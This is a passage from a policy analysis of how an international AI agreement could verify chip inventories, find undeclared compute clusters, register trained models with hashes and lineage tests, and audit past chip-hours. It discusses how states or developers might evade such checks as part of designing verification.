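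None of these options has been tried with chips. An amnesty with a past cut-off date, combined with declarations that omit the chips' origin, looks the most workable because it gets the chips declared without requiring either government to pay for them. The Chemical Weapons Convention made a comparable concession over old buried weapons. However, the US government would have to give up some prosecutions, which would be hard to win support for after November's scandals.

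### An owner, a host and a user in three states

Suppose a Singaporean company owns 2,000 H100s, keeps them in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese AI developer. Malaysia should enter the chips in the register, because inspectors can visit them there and the Malaysian government can order access. Singapore should separately report the chips its companies own abroad, and China should report those its companies rent abroad above some threshold. Only Malaysia's entry would count towards a national total.

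The other two reports are useful because they can contradict Malaysia's. If Malaysia lists 1,500 chips and Singapore reports 2,000, someone has to find the other 500. If the Chinese developer also reports renting 2,000, the missing chips are probably in use, perhaps at a second site that the owner never mentioned. However, American law now gives all three parties a reason not to report the chips, since 2,000 H100s is well above the threshold for a licence. An amnesty that covered only smuggled chips would not remove that reason.

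States can compare shipments in the same way. Suppose the exporters report sending 40,000 H200s to Malaysia, and Malaysia confirms that they all arrived. Malaysia lists 29,000 in its data centers and says it sent 6,000 to Indonesia, so 5,000 are missing. Indonesia reports receiving only 4,500, so another 1,500 are missing. If China then declares 4,200 H200s without giving their origin, the parties can provisionally subtract these from the 6,500 missing chips and look for the other 2,300. They can't be sure that China's chips are among the missing ones unless someone compares serial numbers.

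Records can also disagree when everyone reports honestly. A shipment may be at sea on the reference date, one customs office may count servers while the other counts chips, and goods bound for Malaysia may be recorded as exports to Singapore. But if a smuggler gives both customs offices the same false destination, their records will match and still be wrong, and only a visit to the data center will show that the chips aren't there.

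Some of the necessary records will soon exist. Exporters that use the exemption for American-owned companies in the five newly controlled countries must report each month who bought the chips, where they went, the product and the quantity. National Law Review's list of the required fields does not include serial numbers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The members of Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, have promised stronger safeguards against illicit transfers of AI technology, Business Today reports. They could start comparing export and import figures with each other without waiting for a treaty.

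Matching fails when chips pass through a state outside the agreement. If Quill Trading were in such a state, Malaysia would report 50 servers leaving, but no government would report their arrival or where they went next. An agreement could allow sales to non-members only if the buyer accepts inspections, but that would not help trace servers Quill has already sold.

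## Searching for undeclared clusters

When sales records don't show where chips are, as with the 400 H200s that Lanmere sold to Quill Trading, someone has to look for the building that holds them. How hard that is depends mostly on the size of the cluster. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server. At that rate, Quill's chips would draw about half a megawatt, an ordinary load for a large hospital, yet under the MIRI draft's assumptions they could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about a month. A cluster of 20,000 chips would need only 14 hours, but it would draw 26 megawatts and be much easier to find.

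### What satellites can see

An ordinary satellite photograph shows only the outside of a data center, so analysts look for the equipment around it. When each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less, they can recognize cooling towers by their large round fans, backup generators by their neat rows, and substations by the sharp shadows of their steel frames, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026).

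The Epoch AI *Data Centers* catalogue uses such images to estimate how much power a site can use. For xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, the estimates range from 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published capacity is 300. At 1.3 kilowatts a chip, that range corresponds to 150,000 to 380,000 H100s. An estimate this imprecise could expose a grossly false declaration, but it couldn't reveal that 10,000 chips were missing.

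Photographs are useful for detecting false claims about a known site. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found unfinished foundations in a photograph taken 18 days earlier, and found that the steel was only nearing completion in August, though the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". At Colossus, photographs taken from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines, while xAI had permission for 15, according to the Federation.

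Finding an unknown site is much harder. The Federation calls this kind of imagery poorly suited to discovering data centers, because even a very large one can look like any other big industrial building. Smaller ones may be inside existing offices or factories. The Federation concentrated on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, enough to power roughly 40,000 to 80,000 H100s.

A government can afford the photographs. Commercial prices start at about $15 per square kilometer, so covering all of China once would cost about $144 million, though sharper images can cost many times more. Examining the photographs is harder, since the Federation considers automated detection of data centers mostly conceptual so far.

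Old photographs would be especially useful if the agreement set a retrospective reference date, because they show whether a building existed on that date and how far construction had got. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months to build, according to the Federation, and photographs taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of servers the builders planned. A cluster in a converted warehouse would leave much less of a record.

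Thermal satellites measure heat, which could help to distinguish a working data center from a warehouse. The British company SatVu launched its second thermal satellite in March 2026, and each of its pixels covers 3.5 meters. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the company can detect when a data center starts operating from the heat of its chillers and substations. SatVu has also imaged a cryptocurrency mine in Texas, and according to DataCentreNews UK, it claims that a future fleet could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. These claims come from a company that sells the imagery, and the Federation leaves the study of thermal imagery to later research. Heat alone does not identify a data center, because steelworks and bakeries are also hot, and it cannot reveal chips in storage, which give off none.

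### Electricity and equipment purchases

A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Officials with access to utility records could therefore search for large, flat loads. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a utility to notice the load from a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but not to be able to tell from the load that the site is an AI data center. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run continuously. Officials would also have to rule out cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or an average of 75 megawatts each.

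Scher and colleagues accept this and suggest sending inspectors to every site with unusually high electricity consumption, including all aluminium smelters. Finding the largest sites doesn't require the utility's records, because their transmission lines are visible even in public satellite images. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents has a load similar to that of a big hotel or a cold-storage warehouse. The United States alone has millions of customers with about the same load as a cluster of 100.

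A government looking for a company's undeclared chips can order the utility to provide its records, but a foreign inspector has to request them from the government under suspicion, which could edit them first. The records also don't cover electricity that a site generates for itself. Colossus, for example, generates some of its electricity with turbines.

Equipment purchases are another lead. Baker and colleagues point out that data centers need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' public statements and private documents could reveal hidden data centers. If a manufacturer delivered 15 megawatts' worth of chillers and backup generators to an address with no declared data center, inspectors would have a good reason to visit. When equipment is imported, the exporting country has its own copy of the records, so the buyer's government would find them harder to falsify. Neither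 the MIRI draft nor Koopmanschap and Barten rate this method separately. It presumably stops working below about the same cluster size as the other methods, because hospitals and supermarkets also buy the equipment that a small cluster needs.

### People who know

Building and running a data center takes electricians, cooling engineers, equipment sellers and AI researchers, and any of them might tell investigators about an undeclared one. Scher and Thiergart think investigators could start using interviews, informants and whistleblowers within a year. People can report chips that are switched off or in a warehouse, which satellites can't detect.

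A small site gives fewer people the chance to talk. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden cluster has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%.$$

With 20 people, the chance that at least one reports falls to 18%, and with three people it falls to 3%. Each person's real chance of reporting is unknown, and the chances aren't independent, because the staff of a secret project have all passed the same vetting and fear the same punishment. Scher and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, because they expect states to sign an agreement like theirs only if fear of AI is widespread, in which case some of the staff would share that fear. Leaders could also present reporting as a patriotic or humanitarian duty.

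A technician may not realise that there is anything to report. She knows that her building contains 2,000 chips, but not whether the government declared them. A public register would let her look up the address, but she couldn't do this if the government had put its declarations of military clusters in escrow. The treaty body would then have to accept reports about any cluster and check them against the register.

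Police could also run stings against smugglers and private owners by posing as buyers or sellers of chips, as Scher and colleagues recommend. They would leave this to each country's own police, because few governments would tolerate foreign agents doing it on their territory.

### How small a cluster each method can find

The MIRI draft and *How to Catch a GPU* both rate search methods by cluster size. The draft rates them separately for a government searching its own country and for foreign verifiers. The table gives the ratings for foreign verification, since they matter more when the state itself may be hiding chips. Sizes are in H100-equivalents, and the smallest the draft rates is 16.

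| Method | MIRI draft | Koopmanschap and Barten, nobody hiding the site | Koopmanschap and Barten, owner hiding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Very useful at 10,000 and above, somewhat at 1,000 | Work at 10,000 and above, fail at 1,000 | Work partly at 100,000, fail at 10,000 |
| Aircraft and drones | Same rating as satellites | Work at 10,000 and above, partly at 1,000 | Work partly at 100,000, fail at 10,000 |
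| Electricity monitoring | Very useful at 10,000 and above, no use at 1,000 | Works at 100,000, partly at 10,000 and 1,000 | Works partly at 100,000, fails at 10,000 |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat useful at every size | Yield less as sites shrink | Could complement other methods |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful at every size | Yield less as sites shrink | Could complement other methods |
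| Inspections of suspected sites | Very useful at 100 and above, somewhat at 16 | Not rated as a way of finding sites | Not rated as a way of finding sites |

The MIRI ratings are the drafters' judgment, supported by sensible reasons but no tests. Koopmanschap and Barten's satellite rating is supported by some measurement. They cite a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images as data centers or not. In its sample, the program recognised every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

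Smaller clusters are harder to identify by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers, which are uncommon on smaller buildings. In an American government survey, only 3% of commercial buildings of 18,500 square meters or less had one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital. A site with 100 can use ordinary packaged air conditioning, which 43% of American commercial buildings have.

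Their ratings for hidden sites are judgments, and they say they have not investigated concealment in much depth. The ratings are lower throughout because a determined owner can weaken most of the signals that investigators look for. Nobody has published a measurement of how much lower they should be.

Scher and colleagues disagree most clearly with Koopmanschap and Barten about electricity data. Scher and colleagues consider it very useful to foreign inspectors looking for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, partly because governments share it more readily than other intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten think it works only partly at that size, even if nobody is hiding anything, and they doubt that a hostile state's utilities would cooperate. Their view seems more realistic for states that distrust each other, such as the United States and China. They also disagree about whistleblowers.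 The draft rates them as highly at 16 chips as at 100,000, which is hard to believe because two or three people could look after 16 chips.

Scher and colleagues cite no source for their view that intelligence services can probably find data centers of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. Clymer's program partly supports the claim by showing that software can recognise a data center of that size in a photograph, but a search also requires the software to reject nearly everything else. If a country had 200,000 large industrial buildings and the program wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 2,000 false leads. The owners of the data centers in Clymer's photographs had also presumably not tried to hide them.

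The Federation's more cautious view of searching from scratch counts against the claim, though it considered only ordinary photographs that anyone can buy. Epoch AI's experience is also discouraging, even though it was searching in the United States, where permits are often public and local reporters ask questions. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centers will be so obscure that they appear in no news report, rumor or database, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing power.

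Intelligence agencies may well do better, because they have better satellites, intercepted messages and informants. That is plausible for sites that nobody is hiding, but only a guess for hidden ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the agencies "develop and operationalize unilateral means of AI compute monitoring", which suggests that it doesn't think they have a mature system yet.

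The figure will also change as chips improve, because satellites and utilities detect heat and power while the agreement limits computing. If newer chips do twice as much computing per watt, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only 5 to 7 megawatts, which is below the level at which Clymer's program worked. Negotiators should therefore state the detection limit in megawatts and recalculate the equivalent number of chips for each new generation.

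### From suspicion to inspection

None of these methods proves that a building contains undeclared chips. An inspector who goes inside can usually tell, because racks and cooling equipment make a large data center obvious. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals can help confirm a suspicion, but someone has to place them near the site. According to Scher and Thiergart, methods for finding underground sites may not distinguish a data center from other underground construction. Intercepted communications may reveal little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network.

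Inspectors can't enter every building with a large cooling system, so challenge inspections depend on good leads, often from intelligence agencies, as in several past nuclear cases. In the MIRI draft, one route to an inspection is a formal complaint. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the complaining state can ask for an inspection.

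A state could clear 400 chips out of a room in five days. If it tried to clear 20,000 chips from a site in that time, satellite images might show the trucks, and the power lines and cooling plant would still be there. The complaining state should therefore monitor the site from the time it complains, and preferably earlier.

A challenge can also expose the intelligence sources of the state that makes it. If the United States names one unmarked building among thousands, China will ask how it knew, and may find the informant. An intelligence agency might therefore prefer to leave a suspicion uninvestigated to protect a good source. It could instead include the building in a longer list of sites to inspect, but if the agreement limits the number of inspections, the extra sites would count towards that limit.

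### When every search finds nothing

Most searches will find nothing, either because there is nothing to find or because the site is well hidden. How reassuring this is depends on the chance that the search would have found a site if there were one. Let $p$ be the probability of a hidden site before the search and $m$ the chance that the whole search misses an existing one. After an unsuccessful search, the probability is

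$$\frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1 - p)}.$$

Suppose an agency starts with a 20% probability that a hidden site exists and uses five methods, each of which would find such a site half the time. If the methods are independent, the probability that all five miss an existing site is $0.5^5$, or about 3%. Finding nothing then reduces the probability that a hidden site exists to about 0.8%.

Now suppose that 30% of hidden sites are concealed too well for any of the five methods to find, and that each method finds 71% of the rest. Each method still finds half of all hidden sites, so its record looks the same as before. But together the five find only 70%, and an unsuccessful search reduces the probability to only about 7%.

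An extra method makes little difference in the second case. If the agency added a sixth method that was just as good but failed at the same sites, the probability would stay at about 7%, whereas with six independent methods it would have fallen to 0.4%. A method that works on the well-hidden 30% would help more, even if it is poor at finding the rest.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent, since a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of power. That is true for some sites, but a cluster that draws little power also needs little cooling, so small sites tend to escape both methods, and chips in storage escape both completely. Satellites, aircraft, thermal sensors and electricity meters therefore provide much less independent evidence than four separate methods would. Whistleblowers and sales records are more independent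 of these methods because they can reveal chips that use no power. Comparing declared chips with production totals can also reveal them, but doesn't show where the missing chips are. A state with full control of its companies and officials might still be able to both silence witnesses and falsify records.

The starting probability matters too. A government that initially puts the chance of a hidden site at 50% would still put it at 23% after the same unsuccessful search with the five related methods. Two honest analysts who agree on every fact about the search could therefore still disagree about whether to trust the result. Nobody has measured the detection rates, so any calculation like this for a real country would be largely guesswork.

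### More access, more secrets

No calculation can determine whether 0.8% is low enough or 7% too high. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, argues that this is a political choice. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. These numbers reflected how much doubt, and how much spying, each government would accept, rather than seismology. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

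Daley's example is an agreement to declare large training runs, but his reasoning also applies to searches. Better monitoring can make agreement harder, because access that reassures one side also exposes the other's secrets. While checking the computing in a data center, inspectors may learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips or which buildings serve its spies. Better analysis increases this risk, because a rival can store harmless-looking data today and extract more from it with next year's AI. The inspected state therefore restricts access, which leaves more doubt. Opponents of the agreement in the inspecting state cite this doubt to demand more access, which makes the inspected state more worried about spying.

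Protecting secrets is probably harder during a search for undeclared clusters than during visits to declared sites. A state can prepare a declared data center for inspection, but a challenge inspection can target any building. The unlisted buildings with the most unexplained power use and the tightest security are likely to include weapons plants and intelligence headquarters. To show that one of these holds no AI chips, a state would have to let a rival into a sensitive site unrelated to the agreement.

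Doubt is also useful to people who oppose an agreement for other reasons. During the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions, and opponents chose the ones most favorable to a cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten's findings could also be quoted selectively. An opponent could cite their refusal to rule out hidden sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a supporter could cite the next sentence, on how difficult hiding one would be.

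To address the secrecy problem, Daley proposes limiting inspections to narrow questions, a property he calls filterability. Inspectors would learn only whether the inspected state was complying, and that state could check what they had collected, kept and passed on. In a search, the question might be whether a building contains more than 16 H100-equivalents. A jointly built device could measure the power going into each room, and inspectors would enter only rooms that drew enough to run a cluster. As under managed access, the host could cover everything else in those rooms. Inspectors would need another way to check for chips in storage.

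Inspectors can learn a lot from narrow questions if they can ask enough of them. If a site has between 0 and 100,000 chips, ten yes-or-no answers that each halve the range will narrow it to about 100 chips wide. Daley therefore proposes testing how much information leaks over repeated questions and when a rival combines the answers with other data. Recent research has measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks. Daley says it is still conjecture that the approach would work for AI computing against a hostile state. Rules about inspectors' data also wouldn't restrict what a rival collects separately through satellites and spies.

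Daley also proposes that the parties agree in advance which methods of cheating to test against, have independent teams repeat the tests, and publish the range of uncertainty. An opponent who demanded more access would then have to point to a tested weakness. An international group of scientists set a precedent by developing and testing monitoring methods for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but their work took two decades, which he thinks is too slow for AI.

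Governments could begin with a blind trial. A country would make a secret list of every cluster above 100 chips in one province, and foreign analysts would search the province without seeing the list. Both sides would then compare results. This would give the first measured detection rates by cluster size, including for the clusters of a few hundred chips that satellites miss. But the trial would test only clusters that nobody was trying to hide, and an intelligence agency that took part would show its rival how well it can detect clusters.

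## Declaring trained models and their weights

Model weights are easier to hide than a cluster that fills a room, because they can be stored on a device that fits in a pocket. They can also be sent abroad quickly. A 10-gigabit connection can transfer a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, in under 15 minutes. Chip makers' records give inspectors an upper bound on the number of chips, but anyone with one copy of a model can make a hundred more without buying anything that leaves a record. Inspectors who counted every copy at every declared site would therefore still not know the total number of copies.

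Declaring a model can help establish that it existed by a certain date, how its developer trained it, who held it and where it may run. The date matters most if old models remain lawful. Under MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors would check that data centers do only permitted work, which includes running old models. However, the draft's register lists chips but not models, so inspectors would have no list of models to check against.

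### One entry in a model register

The draft would document new models fairly well. Developers would have to report in advance any training run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, along with its code and data, and the agreement's technical body could ask for the finished weights. The draft requires nothing similar for the older and larger models that remain in use. An entry for such a model might look like the following, in which both the model and the Port Ellery cluster that trained it are invented.

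| Field | Entry | What an inspector can test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Skerry AI | Whether contracts and cloud invoices name this company |
| Training dates | 3 September to 2 November 2027 | Whether the data center's job logs and electricity use fit |
| Cluster | 4,096 H100s at Port Ellery | Whether the chip register lists it |
| Computing used | $8.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | Whether the cluster could do this much in 60 days |
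| Size and data | 400 billion parameters, 3.5 trillion tokens (word fragments) | Whether the file is the right size and the data still exist |
| Parent model | None | Whether tests link the weights to an earlier model |
| Hash of the weights | A 256-bit number | Whether the file gives the same number |
| Evaluation results | Scores on agreed tests | Whether the declared file gets the same scores again |
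| Storage sites | Port Ellery and one backup site | Who has had access there, but not whether other copies exist |
| Permitted to run at | Port Ellery | Whether the site runs this model and no undeclared one |

Inspectors can check the computing figure in two ways. The cluster, at 40% of its peak speed for 60 days, could perform about $8.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Separately, training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the model's size and data give

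$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (3.5 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the ones in use. If Skerry had declared twice as much computing, its figure would not match either result. A developer might overstate a run in this way to account for chip time it had spent on a secret model.

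### What a hash can identify

Skerry calculates the hash of the weights file and publishes it by the cut-off date. Any file that later matches the hash must have existed by that date, so Skerry can't train a forbidden model next year and pass it off as the declared one. Nor can it register a made-up hash and find a model to fit it later. The hash doesn't show how Skerry trained the model, or even that the file contains a working model. To check that the model works, inspectors would have to load the file and run it.

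Two files have matching hashes only if they are identical. A tiny change to one of the 400 billion numbers would break the match, though the model's answers would stay practically the same. Ordinary use also changes the file. Operators round weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4 so that a model needs fewer chips, and customers fine-tune models by training them a little more on their own examples. A mismatch is therefore very weak evidence that one model was not derived from the other.

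Rounding is the easier problem. The developer can list a separate hash for each rounded version. If the rounding procedure always gives the same result, inspectors can round the declared weights on their own and compare the results. Fine-tuned versions are harder, because a popular model can have thousands of them, made by people the developer doesn't know.

Checking the weights while a model is running would also help. Scher and Thiergart suggest using secure areas inside chips to confirm that the model in use is the one inspectors evaluated. They expect simple versions soon, but existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

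### Recognising altered copies

Researchers have developed tests that look for signs that models are related instead of an exact match, partly because of a series of disputes over copying. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that a pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE closely followed that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The correlation was 0.927, while unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. The group's analysis was later removed from the web, and no neutral party could rerun it (Bin Adil and Aamir, *modelDNA*, 2026). A treaty body with its own reference copies of the models could settle such a dispute much more easily.

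*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) presents a particularly rigorous test of whether two models were trained independently. Training starts from random numbers, so the order of a model's internal units is arbitrary, and further training changes the units without reordering them. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the matches keep the original order. If the two models started separately, the order of the matches is random, so researchers can calculate exactly how likely a result is to arise by chance. The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 21 open models. One of these models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as its parent's original training used.

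An owner can defeat this test by shuffling the units along with their connections, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a version that first matches corresponding units in the two models. This version also works on models with different structures, and it still identified related models after the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch. Unlike the original test, however, it doesn't give an exact probability.

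*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares six tests on 56 models from seven families and shows that the tests can fail in different ways.

| Test | What it compares | Related pairs missed | Unrelated pairs wrongly linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | The weights themselves | 8.3% | 0% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that survive shuffling | 6.1% | 0% |
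| REEF | Internal activity on the same inputs | 0% | 100% |
| CREF | Internal responses to chosen concepts | 0% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Attention patterns on pairs of conflicting prompts | 0% | 71.4% |
| TrFP | How internal activity changes from layer to layer | 0% | 0% |

The researchers' own method got the perfect score, and other teams have yet to confirm it. The worst scores depend partly on the cut-off, because the comparison counted any similarity of 0.5 or more as a relationship. AttnDiff gave related pairs an average of 0.99 and unrelated pairs 0.75, so a higher cut-off might separate them much better. A higher cut-off would help REEF less, because its scores for the two groups overlap. Models trained on similar text come to process it in similar ways, even if nobody copied anything. The similarity measure was also flawed, and gave two sets of random numbers a score of 0.976 out of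 1 until Tang and colleagues corrected it.

The models in all seven families were small, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Nobody knows whether the error rates would be the same for a model with a trillion parameters.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool looks practical for a first screening. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes. In the main test it picked the right parent for all 13 models and made no false match in 107 comparisons with unrelated ones. But with only 107 comparisons, the true false-match rate could still be almost 3%. At that rate, inspectors who compared one new model with 75 declared ones would expect about two false matches. The tool also found no match for a model whose makers had expanded it from 32 layers to 48, and it can't reliably tell a copy rounded to 4 bits from a lightly fine-tuned one.

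Developers may refuse to let inspectors read their weights. Some tests need only a model's outputs, but their results are less convincing so far. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tried to identify the parents of five models that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Their method ranked the true parent first for one model and second for the other four. It also scored models trained separately on the same data as more alike (0.48) than models fine-tuned from the same parent (0.39), so it seems to detect shared data at least as strongly as shared ancestry.

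*Stemma* (2026) reports better results from outputs alone, and warns that the signals earlier methods use can shift when someone changes the prompt or adapts the model. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies models by how they refuse requests. This method still works after rounding, fine-tuning and merging with other models, but it is vulnerable to attacks that break a model's safety training, which someone could use to hide the model's origin.

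Every test based on weights misses distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an old one's outputs. This gap is serious in a copyright dispute but matters less for an agreement that limits training, because distillation is itself a training run and counts towards the limits.

A bigger problem is that ancestry doesn't show how much training came afterwards. Suppose a developer trains a declared model for another $10^{25}$ FLOP and calls the result a light fine-tune. A good test would link the new model to its parent, and the developer could present that link as evidence that the model is an old one. Weights tend to drift further from the parent's as training continues, but none of these researchers has converted the drift into an amount of computing. To find out how much training was done, inspectors have to examine how the chips were used.

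### Accounting for past chip time

Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data center's operator keeps a registry of what the chips do, lets inspectors verify it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The same method can test a list of old models, because the declared training runs and everything else the chips did should add up to the past capacity of the declared clusters.

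Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s that ran for 90 days at 40% of its peak speed. It could have performed

$$100{,}000 \times 0.4 \times (9.9 \times 10^{14}) \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 3.1 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}.$$

If the developer declares one run of $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, it has to explain the other $1.1 \times 10^{26}$. The chips may have served users, run experiments, repeated failed work or stood idle. They may also have trained a second large model that the developer didn't declare.

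Chip-hours are easier to work with than FLOP here, because a chip serving users can be occupied all day while doing fairly little arithmetic. The cluster had 216 million chip-hours in those 90 days, and the declared run took about 140 million. Suppose the logs show 50 million spent on serving users, 15 million on experiments, and 6 million on repairs and idle time. That leaves 5 million unexplained, enough for a run of about $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or seven times the MIRI limit.

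The 40% figure is an assumption that a developer could exploit. If the declared run really reached 50% of peak speed, it took only 112 million chip-hours. By claiming 40%, the developer could hide 28 million chip-hours, enough for a secret run of $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best efficiency a given job could reach as an unsolved research problem.

The balance's usefulness depends on the size of the run the parties want to detect. On this cluster, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP takes 29 of the 90 days, which would be hard to hide in the accounts. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP takes seven hours, and old records are unlikely to be accurate enough to rule it out.

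Inspectors would need the scheduler's log, which records the jobs that ran on each chip and when. They would also need the training code, the failure records, the number of user requests, and the checkpoints (copies of the weights that developers save during training). Electricity readings can confirm that the chips were busy, but a monthly bill doesn't show whether they were training a model or answering questions.

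The company under inspection keeps most of these records on its own computers. A developer with a model to hide could relabel its training as work for customers long before inspectors arrived. Outside records are more trustworthy. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all their chips, so the cloud companies have their own invoices for the same hours. Outside records help much less if a state is hiding a military model, because the state may control the developer, the data center and the utility. Baker and colleagues propose sensors and network taps that could check future activity, but not what the chips did before the devices were installed.

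Checkpoints are probably the hardest records to fake. Inspectors can choose two successive checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them with the declared code and data, and check whether the result matches. Both sides would have to trust the data center where this happens. Baker and colleagues also say that researchers still need ways to detect code and data designed to fool such a test. Repeating 1% of a run of $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would take twice the compute allowed by the MIRI limit, or about 58 days on 1,000 H100s, so the parties would have to exempt their own inspectors from it.

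An honest developer may have deleted most of its checkpoints and logs to save space. From the day negotiations begin, governments could order companies to keep these records, which would burden them far less than stopping work. For earlier training runs, the parties would have to accept less evidence.

### Which models stay lawful

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025. Their draft grandfathers these models, partly because many have public weights and nobody could stop people from using them. It treats any further training of a model created before the agreement as post-training and caps it at $10^{23}$ FLOP, which the 100,000-chip cluster would reach in 42 minutes.

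As worded, the cap applies to each run separately. A developer could train an old model with slightly less than $10^{23}$ FLOP, declare the run finished and start another on the same model. Inspectors would probably notice, because they have to approve any run above $10^{22}$ FLOP. But smaller runs need no approval, and a hundred of them could add up to almost $10^{24}$ FLOP. A register with a parent-model field would let inspectors add up all of a model's training since the cut-off date, and the drafters could then cap the total.

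Unfinished runs are harder to classify. A state that discovers a run above the limits must report and halt it, and the run can resume only if the technical body approves. But the draft doesn't define when a model has been "created". Suppose a developer is halfway through a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP when the agreement takes effect. If the latest checkpoint counts as an existing model, the developer can keep it and train it with up to $10^{23}$ more FLOP, or 0.2% of the run's remaining compute. Otherwise, the developer may not be allowed to use the checkpoint at all.

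Either reading gives developers a strong reason to finish training first. With 120 days' warning, the owner of the 100,000-chip cluster could stop serving users and put $4.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP into a final run. Hurried developers may also cut back on testing. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, which makes a rushed record-breaking run especially risky.

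A cut-off date in the past would remove the reason to rush, as it would for chips. But developers who did not record hashes of their weights at the time would have to prove a model's age with dated backups, invoices or release announcements. Negotiators could instead grandfather only models whose hashes they receive by a deadline long before the agreement takes effect. Two weeks' notice would be enough, since calculating a hash takes little compute and reveals nothing about an unreleased model. In that time the same cluster could add at most $4.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The deadline would also settle the status of unfinished runs, because developers could submit their latest checkpoint and keep only that version.

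Developers also have models they have never released, such as early versions, failed experiments and systems for their own staff, and outsiders may not know these exist. A company that wants to use one openly has a good reason to declare it, because an undeclared model would lose its protection. A government that means to use a model in secret lacks this incentive, and may also fear that the evaluation results would reveal what the model can do. It could put the entry in escrow under a hash commitment and open it only if another state raises a question. If it left the model out altogether, inspectors would have to rely on whistleblowers or a gap in the chip-time balance to find it.

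Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are the easiest to assign a date to, because many people already have copies with the same hash and the developer can't quietly substitute a newer file. They are also the hardest to control, since nobody can recall the copies and there is no point in listing storage sites. Bin Adil and Aamir report that Hugging Face, a website where people share models, hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and that by an earlier count more than 60% named no parent model. Registering only the large parent models would be more sensible than registering every model. Inspectors could then use lineage tests when they find an unfamiliar model in a monitored data center.

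Grandfathering existing models is safe only if those models are safe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if running a model could be enough to cause a catastrophe, the parties would have to control its use as well as any further training. If the model were unreleased, the parties could keep its weights in one closely guarded data center. This would not work if the weights were already public.

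### How the European Union treats older models

The closest legal comparison is the EU's AI Act, whose duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Under the Act as adopted, developers who had put a model on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Older models therefore get two extra years, whereas the MIRI draft permanently exempts them from a ban that applies to new ones. Extra time works for the EU because its duties mostly concern documentation, testing and security, which a developer can deal with after training, but no developer can reduce the size of a training run once it is finished.

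The EU AI Act's cut-off depends on the date a developer first offered the model in Europe, which is usually public and easy to prove. An agreement on training couldn't use this test, because models that developers keep to themselves would have no such date. The Act generally doesn't treat a model as being on the market if its developer uses it only for internal work that doesn't affect other people's rights.

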